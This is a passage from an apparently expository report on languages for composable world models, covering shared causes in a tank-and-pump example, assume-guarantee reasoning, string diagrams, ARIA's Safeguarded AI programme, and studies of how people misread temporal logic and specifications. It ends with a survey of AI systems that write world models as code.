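Leaving out a shared cause can produce a larger error than any of these. Suppose the supply team reports only its average failure rate, 1.5% of all days, and the joint applies that rate whatever the weather. The calculated chance of overflow is then 0.0627, which includes less than a third of the added risk, because most of the power cuts now fall on dry days, when they do no harm.

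A backup pump makes the error worse. If the second pump can do the whole job alone and the two lose power independently, both are without power on only 0.25% of rainy days, and the chance of overflow falls from 0.069 to 0.0605. If they share a supply, they stop together and the chance stays at 0.069. A model that wrongly treats the outages as independent would therefore show the backup removing 95% of the added risk when it actually removes none, even if the model describes each pump correctly.

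A language cannot detect a shared cause that nobody has written down, but it can be designed not to assume that two modules are independent until an author declares that they are. Without that declaration, the answer for the two pumps would be a range from 0.06 to 0.069, which would give an engineer a reason to check the wiring.

### What a module assumes and guarantees

A list of shared variables doesn't tell a reader what to expect of them. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a standard method for checking large systems, attaches two statements to each module: what its author assumes about the surroundings, and what the module guarantees in return. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this in a general mathematical form. For a module that moves from state to state in steps, its author has to prove two things:

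```
safe now  and  the assumption holds now   ⇒   safe at the next step
safe now                                  ⇒   the guarantee holds now
```

For the tank, "safe" could mean a level of at most 2 metres. The assumption is that the power is on and no more than 30 mm of rain falls in an hour. The guarantee is that the tank doesn't overflow. For the power supply, the assumption is that the wind stays below 100 km/h, and the guarantee is that the power is on.

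Whoever joins the modules then checks that their guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply everything each module assumes. The guarantees must also imply whatever the whole site is supposed to guarantee. Here the supply's guarantee covers the tank's need for power, so the only assumptions left are the limits on wind and rain. A reader can check this from the declarations without knowing any hydraulics.

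The method also works when two modules depend on each other, for example if the supply's generator takes its cooling water from the tank. The reasoning is not circular, because each guarantee about the present follows from the present state alone and supports the other module's safety one step later. Both modules therefore stay safe if they both start in a safe state.

A supply that fails on 5% of rainy days can't give such a guarantee. Capucci and Myers also cover random systems, but then someone has to define which probability distributions over next states count as safe. If the definition is "safe with probability at least 95%", the combined system can fail it even when each module passes, because the chance that two such modules are both safe may be only 90%. The paper develops the algebra and leaves practical tools to future work.

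A second rule in the paper lets engineers prove safety for a simplified model and transfer the result to a detailed one. Every detailed state must have a simplified counterpart, and every change of state in the detailed model must match one in the simplified model. The second condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the simplified model describes the tank only as low, high or overflowing. Levels of 1.5 and 1.95 metres both count as high, but after an hour of heavy rain perhaps only the tank that started at 1.95 metres has overflowed. A simplified model with a single next state for "high" can't match both cases, so it needs finer levels or has to allow both outcomes.

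### Tracing a change

Suppose the power company repairs a line and the failure rate on rainy days drops from 5% to 2%. The chance of overflow with the switch on falls to 0.0636, so the plan would now meet a limit of 0.065. With the switch off, the chance stays at 0.24, since power makes no difference to an idle pump. A language with declared interfaces lets a program identify which results to recalculate. If the site has an assume-guarantee proof, the tank's half of the proof stays valid after any change inside the supply that preserves the supply's guarantee.

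Programmers track changes with tools such as git, which compare files line by line. If one engineer renames "running" to "pump_running" while a colleague adds a line that uses "running", git can merge the two edits without reporting a conflict, leaving a line that refers to a variable that no longer exists. A tool that stores the variable as a single object, with its name as a label, avoids this. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) describes a related problem with a diagram editor called Semagrams. Tracking its saved files in git was impractical because anyone resolving a conflict would have needed to know the editor's internals. Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) explains that the institute, which develops applications of category theory, wants to store models as structured data for this reason.

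### Boxes, wires and surgery

In the causal diagram of the pump, the variables are nodes and the numbers are somewhere else. A *string diagram* draws each mechanism as a box and each variable as a wire, so the numbers have a place in the drawing. Here is the pump model without its alarm, to be read from left to right:

```
                  ┌──────┐
           ┌──────┤ pump ├──────┐   ┌──────────┐
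┌──────┐   │      └──────┘      └───┤          │
│ rain ├───●                        │ overflow ├───
└──────┘   └────────────────────────┤          │
                                    └──────────┘
```

Each box stands for a table of probabilities. The table for the pump contains 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather. Connecting two boxes means multiplying their tables and summing over the values of the wire between them. The dot copies the value of rain to both boxes, so a reader can see that they share a cause. Two separate rain boxes would treat the weather as two independent variables, which is the mistake in the averaged power supply.

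Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, treat an intervention as an operation on the drawing. To switch the pump on, we remove the box that normally sets it, end the wire that led into that box, and put a new source in its place:

```
                  ┌──────┐
                  │  on  ├──────┐   ┌──────────┐
┌──────┐          └──────┘      └───┤          │
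│ rain ├───┐                        │ overflow ├───
└──────┘   └────────────────────────┤          │
                                    └──────────┘
```

Multiplying the tables now gives 0.06, as before. In their own version, the new source is an even random choice, as in a randomised trial. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) uses a fixed value for do(pump on) and allows many other replacements. In one example, a health policy gives people aged 21 or younger a 90% chance of not smoking, while everyone else behaves as before. The new box for smoking has an extra input wire for age.

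The surgery doesn't depend on the numbers in the boxes, and sometimes we can also tell from the diagram's shape that observations are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. In an invented data set that Jacobs and colleagues use, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. A hidden factor, such as stress, may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the hidden factor has no direct effect on tar. Then we can take the tar box out of the diagram, leaving the rest as one piece with a gap. As long as every combination of smoking, tar and cancer occurs in the data, the data determine both pieces. Rejoining them with the smoking wire cut gives a cancer risk of 54% if people are made to smoke and 25% if they are made not to. Some of the correlation therefore came from the hidden factor, but smoking still roughly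 doubles the risk.

If we remove a box without replacing it, we get what Lorenz and Tull call an *open causal model*, in which some variables lack a mechanism. The tank module is one, since it takes "rain" and "running" from outside. We can connect such models end to end, place them side by side, or give them a shared input. Adding the power supply uses the first and third of these operations, because its output feeds the tank through the switch and both modules take "rain" as an input.

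Lorenz and Tull think string diagrams are probably the most natural language for causal reasoning, and hope that schools might one day teach them. They support this view with worked examples. It would take experiments to find out whether other readers make fewer mistakes with string diagrams than with equations.

### Joining summaries

Engineers also connect circuits, differential equations and many other systems through interfaces. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out a common framework for this using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. Anyone who introduces a new kind of system has to specify its interfaces, the patterns for connecting them, what results from a connection, and the *maps* between systems, such as the map from a detailed model to its summary. The framework leaves the term "system" itself undefined.

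The "double" in the title refers to double categories, which have two directions of composition. In a string diagram, one direction is plugging boxes together, and the other is replacing a box with a coarser one. The framework covers how these fit together, and in particular when joining the summaries of two modules gives a correct summary of the joined modules. The averaged power supply doesn't meet this condition. Its failure rate of 1.5% is a good summary of the supply alone, but joining it to the tank gives 0.0627, while the detailed models give 0.069, because the summary omits the wire for rain required for the connection.

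Earlier frameworks handled joining systems well, but they mostly limited maps to systems with identical interfaces or required every interface to divide cleanly into inputs and outputs. The new framework drops both restrictions, though Libkind and Myers acknowledge that often only some of the whole's behaviour can be computed from its parts.

### What ARIA asked for in 2024

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has paid for much of the recent work on joining models. Its April 2024 call for proposals listed what a language for world models should eventually be able to do.

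| Requirement | What ARIA asked for | An example from the tank site |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of system | Differential equations, random processes, games, causal models, probabilistic and logic programs, and mixtures of continuous and discrete change | A level that rises smoothly and a switch that jumps |
| Kinds of uncertainty | Chance, nondeterminism and processes that may return no result, with credal sets as a starting point | Rain, the operator's choice and a dead sensor |
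| Ways of composing | Switching between modes, systems that must agree at a shared boundary, and one system setting another's parameters | Normal and emergency operation, two tanks joined by a pipe, and power for the pump |
| Relations between models | Exact simulation, a summary that allows everything the detailed model can do, and approximation within a known distance | A three-level tank in place of a continuous one |
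| Proof certificates | At least two kinds of proof that a program can check, about probabilities at different times | A proof that the chance of overflow stays below 5% all week |
| Version control | Small changes to a part that need only small changes to the whole and its proofs | A new failure rate for the power supply |

The language was also supposed to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. ARIA didn't expect any single applicant to know all these fields. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, split among 10 to 16 projects, and planned for one lead author to turn the results into a dissertation-length definition of the language.

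The call also states that ARIA cares more about the length of a description than about how hard it is to compute with. This is nearly the opposite of Levesque and Brachman's advice to restrict a language until inference is fast. ARIA's preference makes sense if the scarce resource is the attention of the model's readers, and if something else can search for proofs. The proof certificates make this feasible, since a program can often check a proof quickly even when finding it took enormous effort. But if the search fails, the reader has a short model and no answer. The Σ notation for causal probabilities had a similar drawback, since it shortened formulas but made the worst cases much harder.

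### The plan of May 2026

In 2025, ARIA dropped its plans for specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for them, out of a total budget of £59 million, into mathematical tools. In ARIA's interview about the change, Dalrymple recalled thinking that the programme would more likely than not have chosen no team for the next phase of machine learning work. Ammann's thesis gives a second reason for the new direction. International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

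The theory also has a new aim, which is to find a common substrate, or "meta-ontology" as the thesis calls it, in which others can define specialised languages and combine them. Ammann argues that building any one modelling language into the tools would limit what people could use them for. The substrate should place almost no restriction on the systems described in it, so their states may be continuous or even infinite-dimensional. The programme hopes to build it with category theory, because circuits, Petri nets, string diagrams and the syntax trees of programs all consist of objects related under specific rules.

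The hardest part of joining two models is reconciling what they mean and assume, even when they share that common form. Both can be diagrams in the categorical sense and still disagree about what counts as rain, or about whether power cuts are related to the severity of storms. Someone who knows the site has to settle these questions, whatever language the models are written in.

Ammann compares the ambition with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the foundation of modern databases. But databases owe much of their speed to leaving nothing uncertain, which a substrate that must represent every kind of uncertainty can't do.

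According to the thesis, AI agents will probably use the tools more than people will. The tools would therefore store models as structured objects instead of text files, and people would read text or diagrams generated from them. When two edits clash, the tools should show which constraint they violate. They should also keep abandoned versions and accept a theorem only with a proof. These features are planned, and the programme is still building the software.

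In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. One result is the paper by Capucci and Myers, who both had ARIA grants for it. Myers also leads a funded project on double categorical systems theory. There is now a good deal of mathematics about how models and proofs should fit together, but not yet the language the 2024 call described. Its definition was still an intended output in August 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

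### CatColab

CatColab, a web application from the Topos Institute, is the closest to a usable example. It lets several people edit a formal model at once. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version in October 2024, and its *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) still described it as an early alpha. Users choose among several modelling languages, such as Petri nets or stock-and-flow diagrams. The model is a formal object, and any picture of it is generated from that object.

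According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), every language in the tool now lets users join models by sharing variables. In one example, a user takes two copies of a small predator–prey model and treats the predator in the first and the prey in the second as the same variable, which produces a food chain where foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. A new view shows only the two copies and the variables that connect them, so a reader can see how the model fits together before reading what is inside each copy. The view can't show an influence that is missing from the model, such as a drought that harms both grass and rabbits.

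The same release lets users write certain differential equations directly, as models they can join and simulate. Previously, they relied on standard recipes for turning a diagram into equations, and the same diagram behaves differently under different recipes. The release also adds a history of time-stamped edits with undo, which is much less than the branching and merging in Ammann's plan.

The long-term aim, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab* page, is for anyone to contribute in a language they are comfortable with, from plain English to partial differential equations, and for the tool to combine the contributions as automatically as possible. The new joining feature is a first step towards this, as it works within each language. In July 2026, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) still described integrating a separate system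 for partial differential equations as a challenge.

### One language or many

In *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, the essayist Gwern gives a general reason to expect specialised languages to work better than a single general-purpose one. Specialised notations have been very useful. Arabic numerals made division routine, and regular expressions let programmers describe patterns in text in a few characters. Gwern finds no sign that languages meant to improve thinking about everything have made anyone more rational. Examples include the language John Wilkins devised in the seventeenth century, which sorted the universe into forty categories, and Lojban, a modern language with a logical grammar.

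Gwern's explanation is that a notation stores what people in a field have learned about which operations matter. It makes those operations shorter to write and everything else longer. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism began as 20 equations and shrank to four as physicists worked out which ideas were central. A language that covers every field can only store knowledge that is useful in every field, and people seem to pick that up without a special language. General languages are still used as "glue" between specialised ones.

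This is a strong argument against writing every world model in one notation, because a hydraulic engineer and an epidemiologist would both lose the shortcuts of their fields. But Gwern is writing about languages meant to improve human thought, and a common language for world models only has to connect them. If anything, the argument supports letting specialists keep their notations and connecting their models with a common language. People now use English for this, but it has no fixed semantics to determine what "the same rain" means.

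Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) argues for a similar design on political grounds. If a city asks residents for their views on zoning and insists on one modelling language, it excludes everyone who can't use it, but if it accepts plain text, officials combine the answers in ways nobody can check. The essay proposes a single method for constructing languages, precise enough to describe translations between them.

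Using many languages means translating models between them. Ten languages need 90 one-way translators if each connects directly to every other, but only 20 if they all go through a common intermediate language. Each translator must also preserve the answers a model gives. For example, nearly identical texts in ProbLog and OmegaC give different answers to the manager's question about last night's flood, so a translator that matched them line by line would change the answer without warning.

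A common language that can express everything in the specialised ones also has their worst inference problems. One way to limit this is to keep proofs inside the modules, in languages where inference is guaranteed to finish, and use the common language only to describe how the modules connect. It would need to express units and time steps, which variables are shared, what is independent of what, which interventions each module supports, and what each module assumes and guarantees. This is much less than Ammann's substrate is meant to express, and translations could no longer be proved correct within one system. It seems enough for the tank site, where the two teams could keep their own notations and an engineer who knew neither could still find the line about the shared power supply and ask whether it was true.

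## How well people read and check formal notation

An engineer who finds the line about the shared power supply still has to read it correctly and work out what it allows. Advocates of formal notation often assume that people can do this. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can interpret temporal logic, a family of logics for stating what must happen and when. None of those papers tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

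### Would these rules keep the robot safe?

In signal temporal logic, G[0,60] in front of a statement means that it holds at every moment from 0 to 60, and F[0,60] means that it holds at some moment in that period. With times in minutes, someone might write these rules for a tank that overflows at 2 metres:

```
F[0,30] (level < 1)    and    G[30,60] (level < 1.5)
```

Under two rules, the level in a tank must drop below 1 metre at some point in the first half hour and stay below 1.5 metres in the second. These rules don't prevent an overflow during the hour, because the tank could overflow after ten minutes and then drain in time to obey both. Each rule is simple to understand, but a reader can miss this by imagining only a level that falls steadily.

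Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults this kind of question about a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to bring the flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions with rules for the blue team. For each one, they had to decide whether the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), no plan could obey them, or some plan would obey them and still lose. Participants practised first, with feedback, and earned extra money for correct answers.

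Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who approved every case would have scored about 50%.

The rules appeared as formulas, indented lines of near-English or decision trees. Participants preferred the near-English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, though the longest had only 49 symbols.

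Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, this error is worse than rejecting a valid rule, because the check is meant to catch bad rules.

Accuracy correlated only weakly with familiarity with formal methods (0.28). The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts rarely check rules by hand and may need different practice, perhaps closer to an auditor's. They also describe older studies of Z, a notation for specifying software. In one, students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another, years of experience predicted accuracy better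 than the type of training did.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with active learning, in which students learn by doing. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. Approving the rules required three winning paths that obeyed them, and rejecting the rules required one losing path that obeyed them. For one of these groups, software checked that the paths obeyed the rules.

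| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62 ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, not checked | 66 ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required and checked | 67 ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy weren't significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, but guessing between two answers would give 50%, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45%. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

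Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve rules may depend on the task. But in the group whose paths went unchecked, people who wrongly approved invalid rules were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed those rules than people who correctly rejected them. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed a path that obeyed the rules and still lost. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

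Both experiments used an artificial game and a single session, and many participants were new to logic. An engineer who has worked with the same tanks for ten years would probably do better. But a real site has far more rules, and a flood-free year is harder to define precisely than a win on a grid.

### When "if" doesn't mean "whenever"

People also misread single formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of steps using operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and the audience, which knew some LTL, didn't notice.

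They tested students on a logic course and researchers who had met LTL before. When 57 students translated formulas into English, 23% of their answers were wrong, compared with 15% for 29 researchers. Going from English to formulas was about twice as hard, with error rates of 47% and 28%. One of the formulas they had to read was

```
red => X(X(X(red)))
```

It means that if the red light is on now, it is on three steps from now. Many readers thought it meant that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three steps later. The difference shows up in this sequence:

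| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | off | on | off | off | off | off |

The light is on at step 0 and at step 3, so the formula is true. It would be false under the misreading, because the light is on at step 3 but off at step 6. If the light is off at step 0, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards. To express "whenever", the writer has to put a G in front of it. This formula accounted for eight of the 13 cases in which students misread a formula by adding or dropping an "always", and for four of the five such cases among researchers.

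The same mistake could be dangerous in the tank example. The formula `overflow => X(alarm)` requires an alarm only if the tank is overflowing at step 0. If the tank is fine at the start and overflows an hour later with no alarm, the formula is still true. Anyone used to the six-line pump model could easily make this mistake, because "alarm if overflow" applies there in every case without an "always".

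English words can mislead as well. In LTL, "the pump runs until the tank is empty" guarantees that the tank will be empty at some point. About half of the students, and nine of 11 in a later group who explained their reasoning aloud, interpreted this in ways that let the pump run forever. Electrum, a language that uses words instead of letters, wrote X as `after`, so some students wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as they might in English. Electrum treated the gap before `after` as an unwritten "and", so it accepted the line with a meaning they hadn't intended. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` for later students. They also persuaded the board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, to remove this implicit "and" from the language.

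This is another way for labels to suggest too much, as in McDermott's complaint. Siu and colleagues report that one of the studies of Z found a similar problem with names. When a specification mentioned real objects, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning about them and stopped following the logic.

The participants in *Little Tricky Logic* had no program to test their formulas. Such a program would have caught some of the errors but, as Greenman and colleagues point out, it can't catch them all. If an engineer misunderstands a requirement and bases both the formula and the system on that misunderstanding, the two will agree and the program will report no problem.

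### Controlled English

A *controlled natural language* is a restricted form of a language such as English that a program can translate into logic in exactly one way. Tobias Kuhn compared one with a conventional notation in *The Understandability of OWL Statements in Controlled English* (2013). OWL is a standard language for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. The statement `Pump SubClassOf feeds some Tank` in a conventional OWL notation becomes "Every pump feeds a tank" in controlled English.

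Kuhn showed people small diagrams of individuals and their relations, and asked whether various statements were true of them. People understood the controlled English better, learned it faster and preferred it. Near-English was no better than formulas in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, but the task there was different. Kuhn's participants compared a sentence with one situation in front of them, whereas those in the capture-the-flag study had to consider every plan the rules allowed. Controlled English probably removes the difficulty of reading the notation, but not of working out the consequences.

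A controlled language also looks easier to understand than it is. "Every pump feeds a tank" could mean that all the pumps feed the same tank, or that each pump feeds a tank, possibly a different one. A controlled language has to choose one meaning, and readers who don't know which may not realise there was a choice. Readers who see a formal keyword such as `SubClassOf` at least know they have something to look up.

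### Reviewing specifications

AI systems now write many specifications, so people increasingly have to judge formal text that they didn't write. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that generates specifications for existing programs and reports a study with 17 graduate students trained in the specification language. The students rated how far each specification helped them understand the program, and SpecSyn's scored about as well as the reference specifications. The study didn't test their understanding, though, and the capture-the-flag experiment is a reason not to treat confidence as comprehension.

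Careful reading by an expert does find errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that one of its authors, who knew the formal language Lean, checked all 300 reference problems in a new benchmark against their English descriptions. The reviewer worked through each problem part by part, without AI help, and had to support every reported error with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. This review found 21 problems with confirmed errors. An attempt to prove the reference solutions correct found one more that the reviewer had missed, and it is unknown how many errors both checks missed.

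Experts also miss simple omissions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require every common element to be in the result. Each line was correct, so checking the lines one at a time would not reveal the omission.

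People may also understand a model less well if they had little part in writing it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who built a program with a coding agent could answer fewer questions about the code than people who used a chatbot. The effect held for three of four types of question. An engineer who asks an agent to write a model of the site could well have the same trouble understanding it.

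A good test of readability has to distinguish reading from guessing. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a test that compares five specifications, each written in both Lean and a less familiar language. Some questions would ask about things the specification leaves open, so the correct answer would be that it doesn't say. One specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from expectation instead of from the text. As of November 2026, nobody had run this experiment. The same two methods would work for a world model. A tester could ask whether the tank ever overflows in dry weather under an open-world reading, or swap the 0.2 and the 0.8 and check whether readers notice.

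### A readable core or readable views

Designers can make a language suit readers like these in two ways. They can make the core language, which the inference programs work on, readable, so people approve the same text the machine uses. Or they can build the core for machines and have software generate *views* of it, such as diagrams, paraphrases, counterexamples and answers to queries.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has chosen views, and Ammann gives a separate part of the programme the job of helping people write and review models and specifications. The tools should let people move between informal and formal statements and between text and diagrams, and should help several parties with partial knowledge work out what they want a specification to require. For auditing, the tools should show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. While a system is running, a monitor should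 compare new observations with the model and report any that don't fit, which could reveal an error that every reader missed.

The software company HASH leads this work. It is developing a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run side by side. It is also studying how people and AI agents can write and audit models together. Ammann lists capabilities the programme would like to see, so for now evidence that such views help has to come from elsewhere.

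The most encouraging result comes from TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop. When a user requests a program, TiCoder generates several candidates and searches for inputs that give different outputs. For example, if the user wants the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user marks that output as wrong, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

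That was a small study of short programs, but its result fits well with the failure of active learning in the robot game. Hurley and colleagues asked people to find the revealing cases themselves, and many couldn't. With TiCoder, the software finds the case and the person only judges it. Hurley and colleagues suggest the same division of labour for temporal logic. For `overflow => X(alarm)`, a tool could show the engineer a tank that starts dry and overflows at step 5 with no alarm, and ask whether the rule should allow this. The engineer would probably spot the missing "always" at once.

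### Testing a specification with generated cases

*Property-based testing* is a cheap way to find such cases. A program generates many random inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, apply it to specifications before anyone writes the program. Take this specification for an alarm:

```
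if the alarm sounds, the tank is overflowing
```

A test case consists of a situation and the right response to it, for example that the tank is overflowing and the alarm should sound. Their method makes three checks:

1. The situation is one that the specification covers.
2. The specification accepts the right response.
3. The specification rejects every other response.

The alarm specification passes the first two checks and fails the third. If the alarm stays silent, the "if" part is false and the specification is satisfied, so it accepts an alarm that never sounds. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this. In Feng and colleagues' example, a program must recognise lists that have been sorted and then rotated, and the faulty specification accepts a program that always returns "no".

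They also tried the method on two published benchmarks, whose reference specifications other researchers were already using. They found problems in 16 of 189 entries in one and 18 of 161 in the other, and most of these specifications were too weak. Random testing alone found 13 of the 16, in nine minutes. Comparing specifications with the help of an AI prover took about eight hours. The benchmarks' developers have accepted 33 of the 34 findings, and the other was still under review.

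Someone who can't read Lean can also look through the accepted cases, which list situations and responses, to see what the specification requires. But the list covers only those situations. Three of the specifications that Feng and colleagues' system generated were too strict in unusual situations, and testing missed this because none of the test cases was unusual in that way.

The third check is harder to apply to world models because it assumes that each situation has one right response. A rainy night with the pump running can end with or without an overflow, and a correct pump model has to allow both. A tester could compare probabilities instead, but would need a trustworthy source for the right ones. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is correct, since it is supposed to capture what the user wants. For a model of the weather or a pump, somebody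 also has to compare the model with the site's records.

### Trusting the translator

People who rely on views have to trust the software that generates them. Suppose it translates `overflow => X(alarm)` as "whenever the tank overflows, the alarm sounds at the next step". This is the same mistake that the readers of LTL made. An engineer couldn't detect it from the sentence alone, and by approving the sentence would approve a rule that the model doesn't contain.

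Some views require readers to trust the software much less than others do. A short independent program can replay a counterexample against the model, and if the counterexample holds up, the fault is real however the software found it. The reliability of a report that there are no counterexamples depends on how thoroughly the software searched. A diagram may be accurate and still leave out what matters, as the first diagram of the pump left out all the probabilities.

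Paraphrases by a language model are the hardest to trust, because no fixed rule connects the sentence with the formula. A translator that uses one template for each construct in the core language is safer, since a specialist can check each template once, but it produces stilted English like Cyc's. Another check is to translate the paraphrase back into a formula and compare it with the original, but this misses any error that the translator makes in both directions. For example, if the translator treats "until" as allowing the pump to run forever in both directions, the formulas will match despite the error.

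A readable core lets people read the model without a translator, though they can still misread it, and they still have to trust the programs that draw conclusions from it. They can also consult it when two views disagree. So it seems unwise to build a core that only machines can read, even if most people will never look at it. The core could have a complete text form, generated by fixed templates, in which a specialist can find every assumption and number. The engineers at the tank site could then work mainly from cases and counterexamples. The specialist would need those too, because the experts in the robot game were confident even when they were wrong.

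## Models written by AI systems, and whether the AI uses them

Writing Cyc's world model took 2,000 person-years. Language models can now write small world models very cheaply. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), they turned the rules of several games into Python programs, and the fees for all the experiments came to about $2. But a model written this way may be wrong, and the system that wrote it may not use it.

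### Choosing the language before learning

Many researchers hope a neural network will develop good representations by itself if its design includes the right "inductive biases", such as an assumption that objects rarely affect one another. Geffner objects that this leaves open what the network is supposed to learn. Researchers who first choose a language with known semantics can state the problem exactly, as finding the simplest model in that language that fits the data. On this view, the weakness of symbolic AI was that people had to write every model by hand, not the languages they wrote them in.

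Geffner's main example uses planning languages. A program receives a few graphs in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action between states, with no information about what the states contain. It searches for the simplest set of action descriptions that would generate exactly these graphs, given a suitable list of objects for each. Because the descriptions don't mention particular objects, whatever the program learns from a puzzle with three blocks also applies to one with thirty. Researchers have used this method to recover the rules of stacking blocks and of the Tower of Hanoi. The relations it finds have no names, so a person still has to work out which one means "on top of".

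Since then, most researchers have settled on Python, largely because language models write it well. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) got much better results by asking language models for simple Python without randomness than by asking for probabilistic programs, presumably because the models see far more ordinary Python in training. Newer models may cope better, but anyone designing a new language for world models still has to consider how little of it language models will have seen. Some systems combine languages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes TheoryCoder, which plans the main steps in PDDL and works out the details in Python.

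### Propose, run, compare, revise

Systems that write world models mostly follow the same cycle. A language model proposes a program, a computer runs it and compares its predictions with recorded data, and the language model revises whatever failed.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and five recorded games. Gemini wrote Python functions that determine which moves are legal, what each move does and when the game ends. Every recorded move served as a test. When the program failed one, Gemini got the error message and tried again. The system kept several versions and tended to go back to those that had passed many tests or received few repairs. During play, a separate search program used the Python model to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

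This method beat or matched Gemini's own choice of moves in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them before. Gemini wrote a correct program for each of the five games without hidden information. It did worst on gin rummy, a card game with hidden hands and several stages of scoring, where its program still predicted only about three quarters of new moves correctly after 500 calls to Gemini. The method still did well against Gemini at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini plays the game very badly and often forfeits.

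A single large program is hard to repair, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues split the model into hundreds of small ones. One might contain only the law that a player who touches a skull dies. The system gives each small program a weight, adjusts the weights to fit the data, and deletes programs whose weight falls too low. It combines the predictions by multiplication:

```
P(outcome)  ∝  P₁(outcome)^w₁  ×  P₂(outcome)^w₂  ×  …
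```

The test games included Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. After a demonstration of under 1,000 frames that never earned a reward, the system was the only method tested that collected the key.

The laws are small, but the model combines them by multiplication, which makes them harder to interpret than the lines of the pump model. Suppose one law gives an overflow a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.5, and doubling the first law's weight lowers it to 0.2. To learn what the model predicts, a reader therefore has to find every law that applies and its weight.

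*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that makes this search easier by giving each law a condition. Only laws whose conditions hold contribute to a prediction, and only their weights change once the result is observed. The agent learned from a single life in a version of Crafter, a survival game with zombies that move partly at random. In a test that mixed the true next state with altered copies, OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method of fitting weights and 8.5% for guessing.

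That is still a poor score, but in three tests the model correctly predicted which of two plans would work better. For example, it predicted that making a sword before fighting zombies would do 2.03 units of damage per second, and that fighting at once would do 1.67. The true figures were 2.0 and 1.0, so it badly overrated the worse plan.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

In those systems, researchers fixed the procedure for revising the program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, let the language model direct the whole cycle, starting without any rules. Their software, also called Schema, supports four steps:

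1. The agent writes a program that predicts what it will see after each action.
2. Schema replays everything that has happened so far and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The agent can search inside the program for actions that would reach a goal or test an idea.
4. Schema carries out the chosen actions one at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

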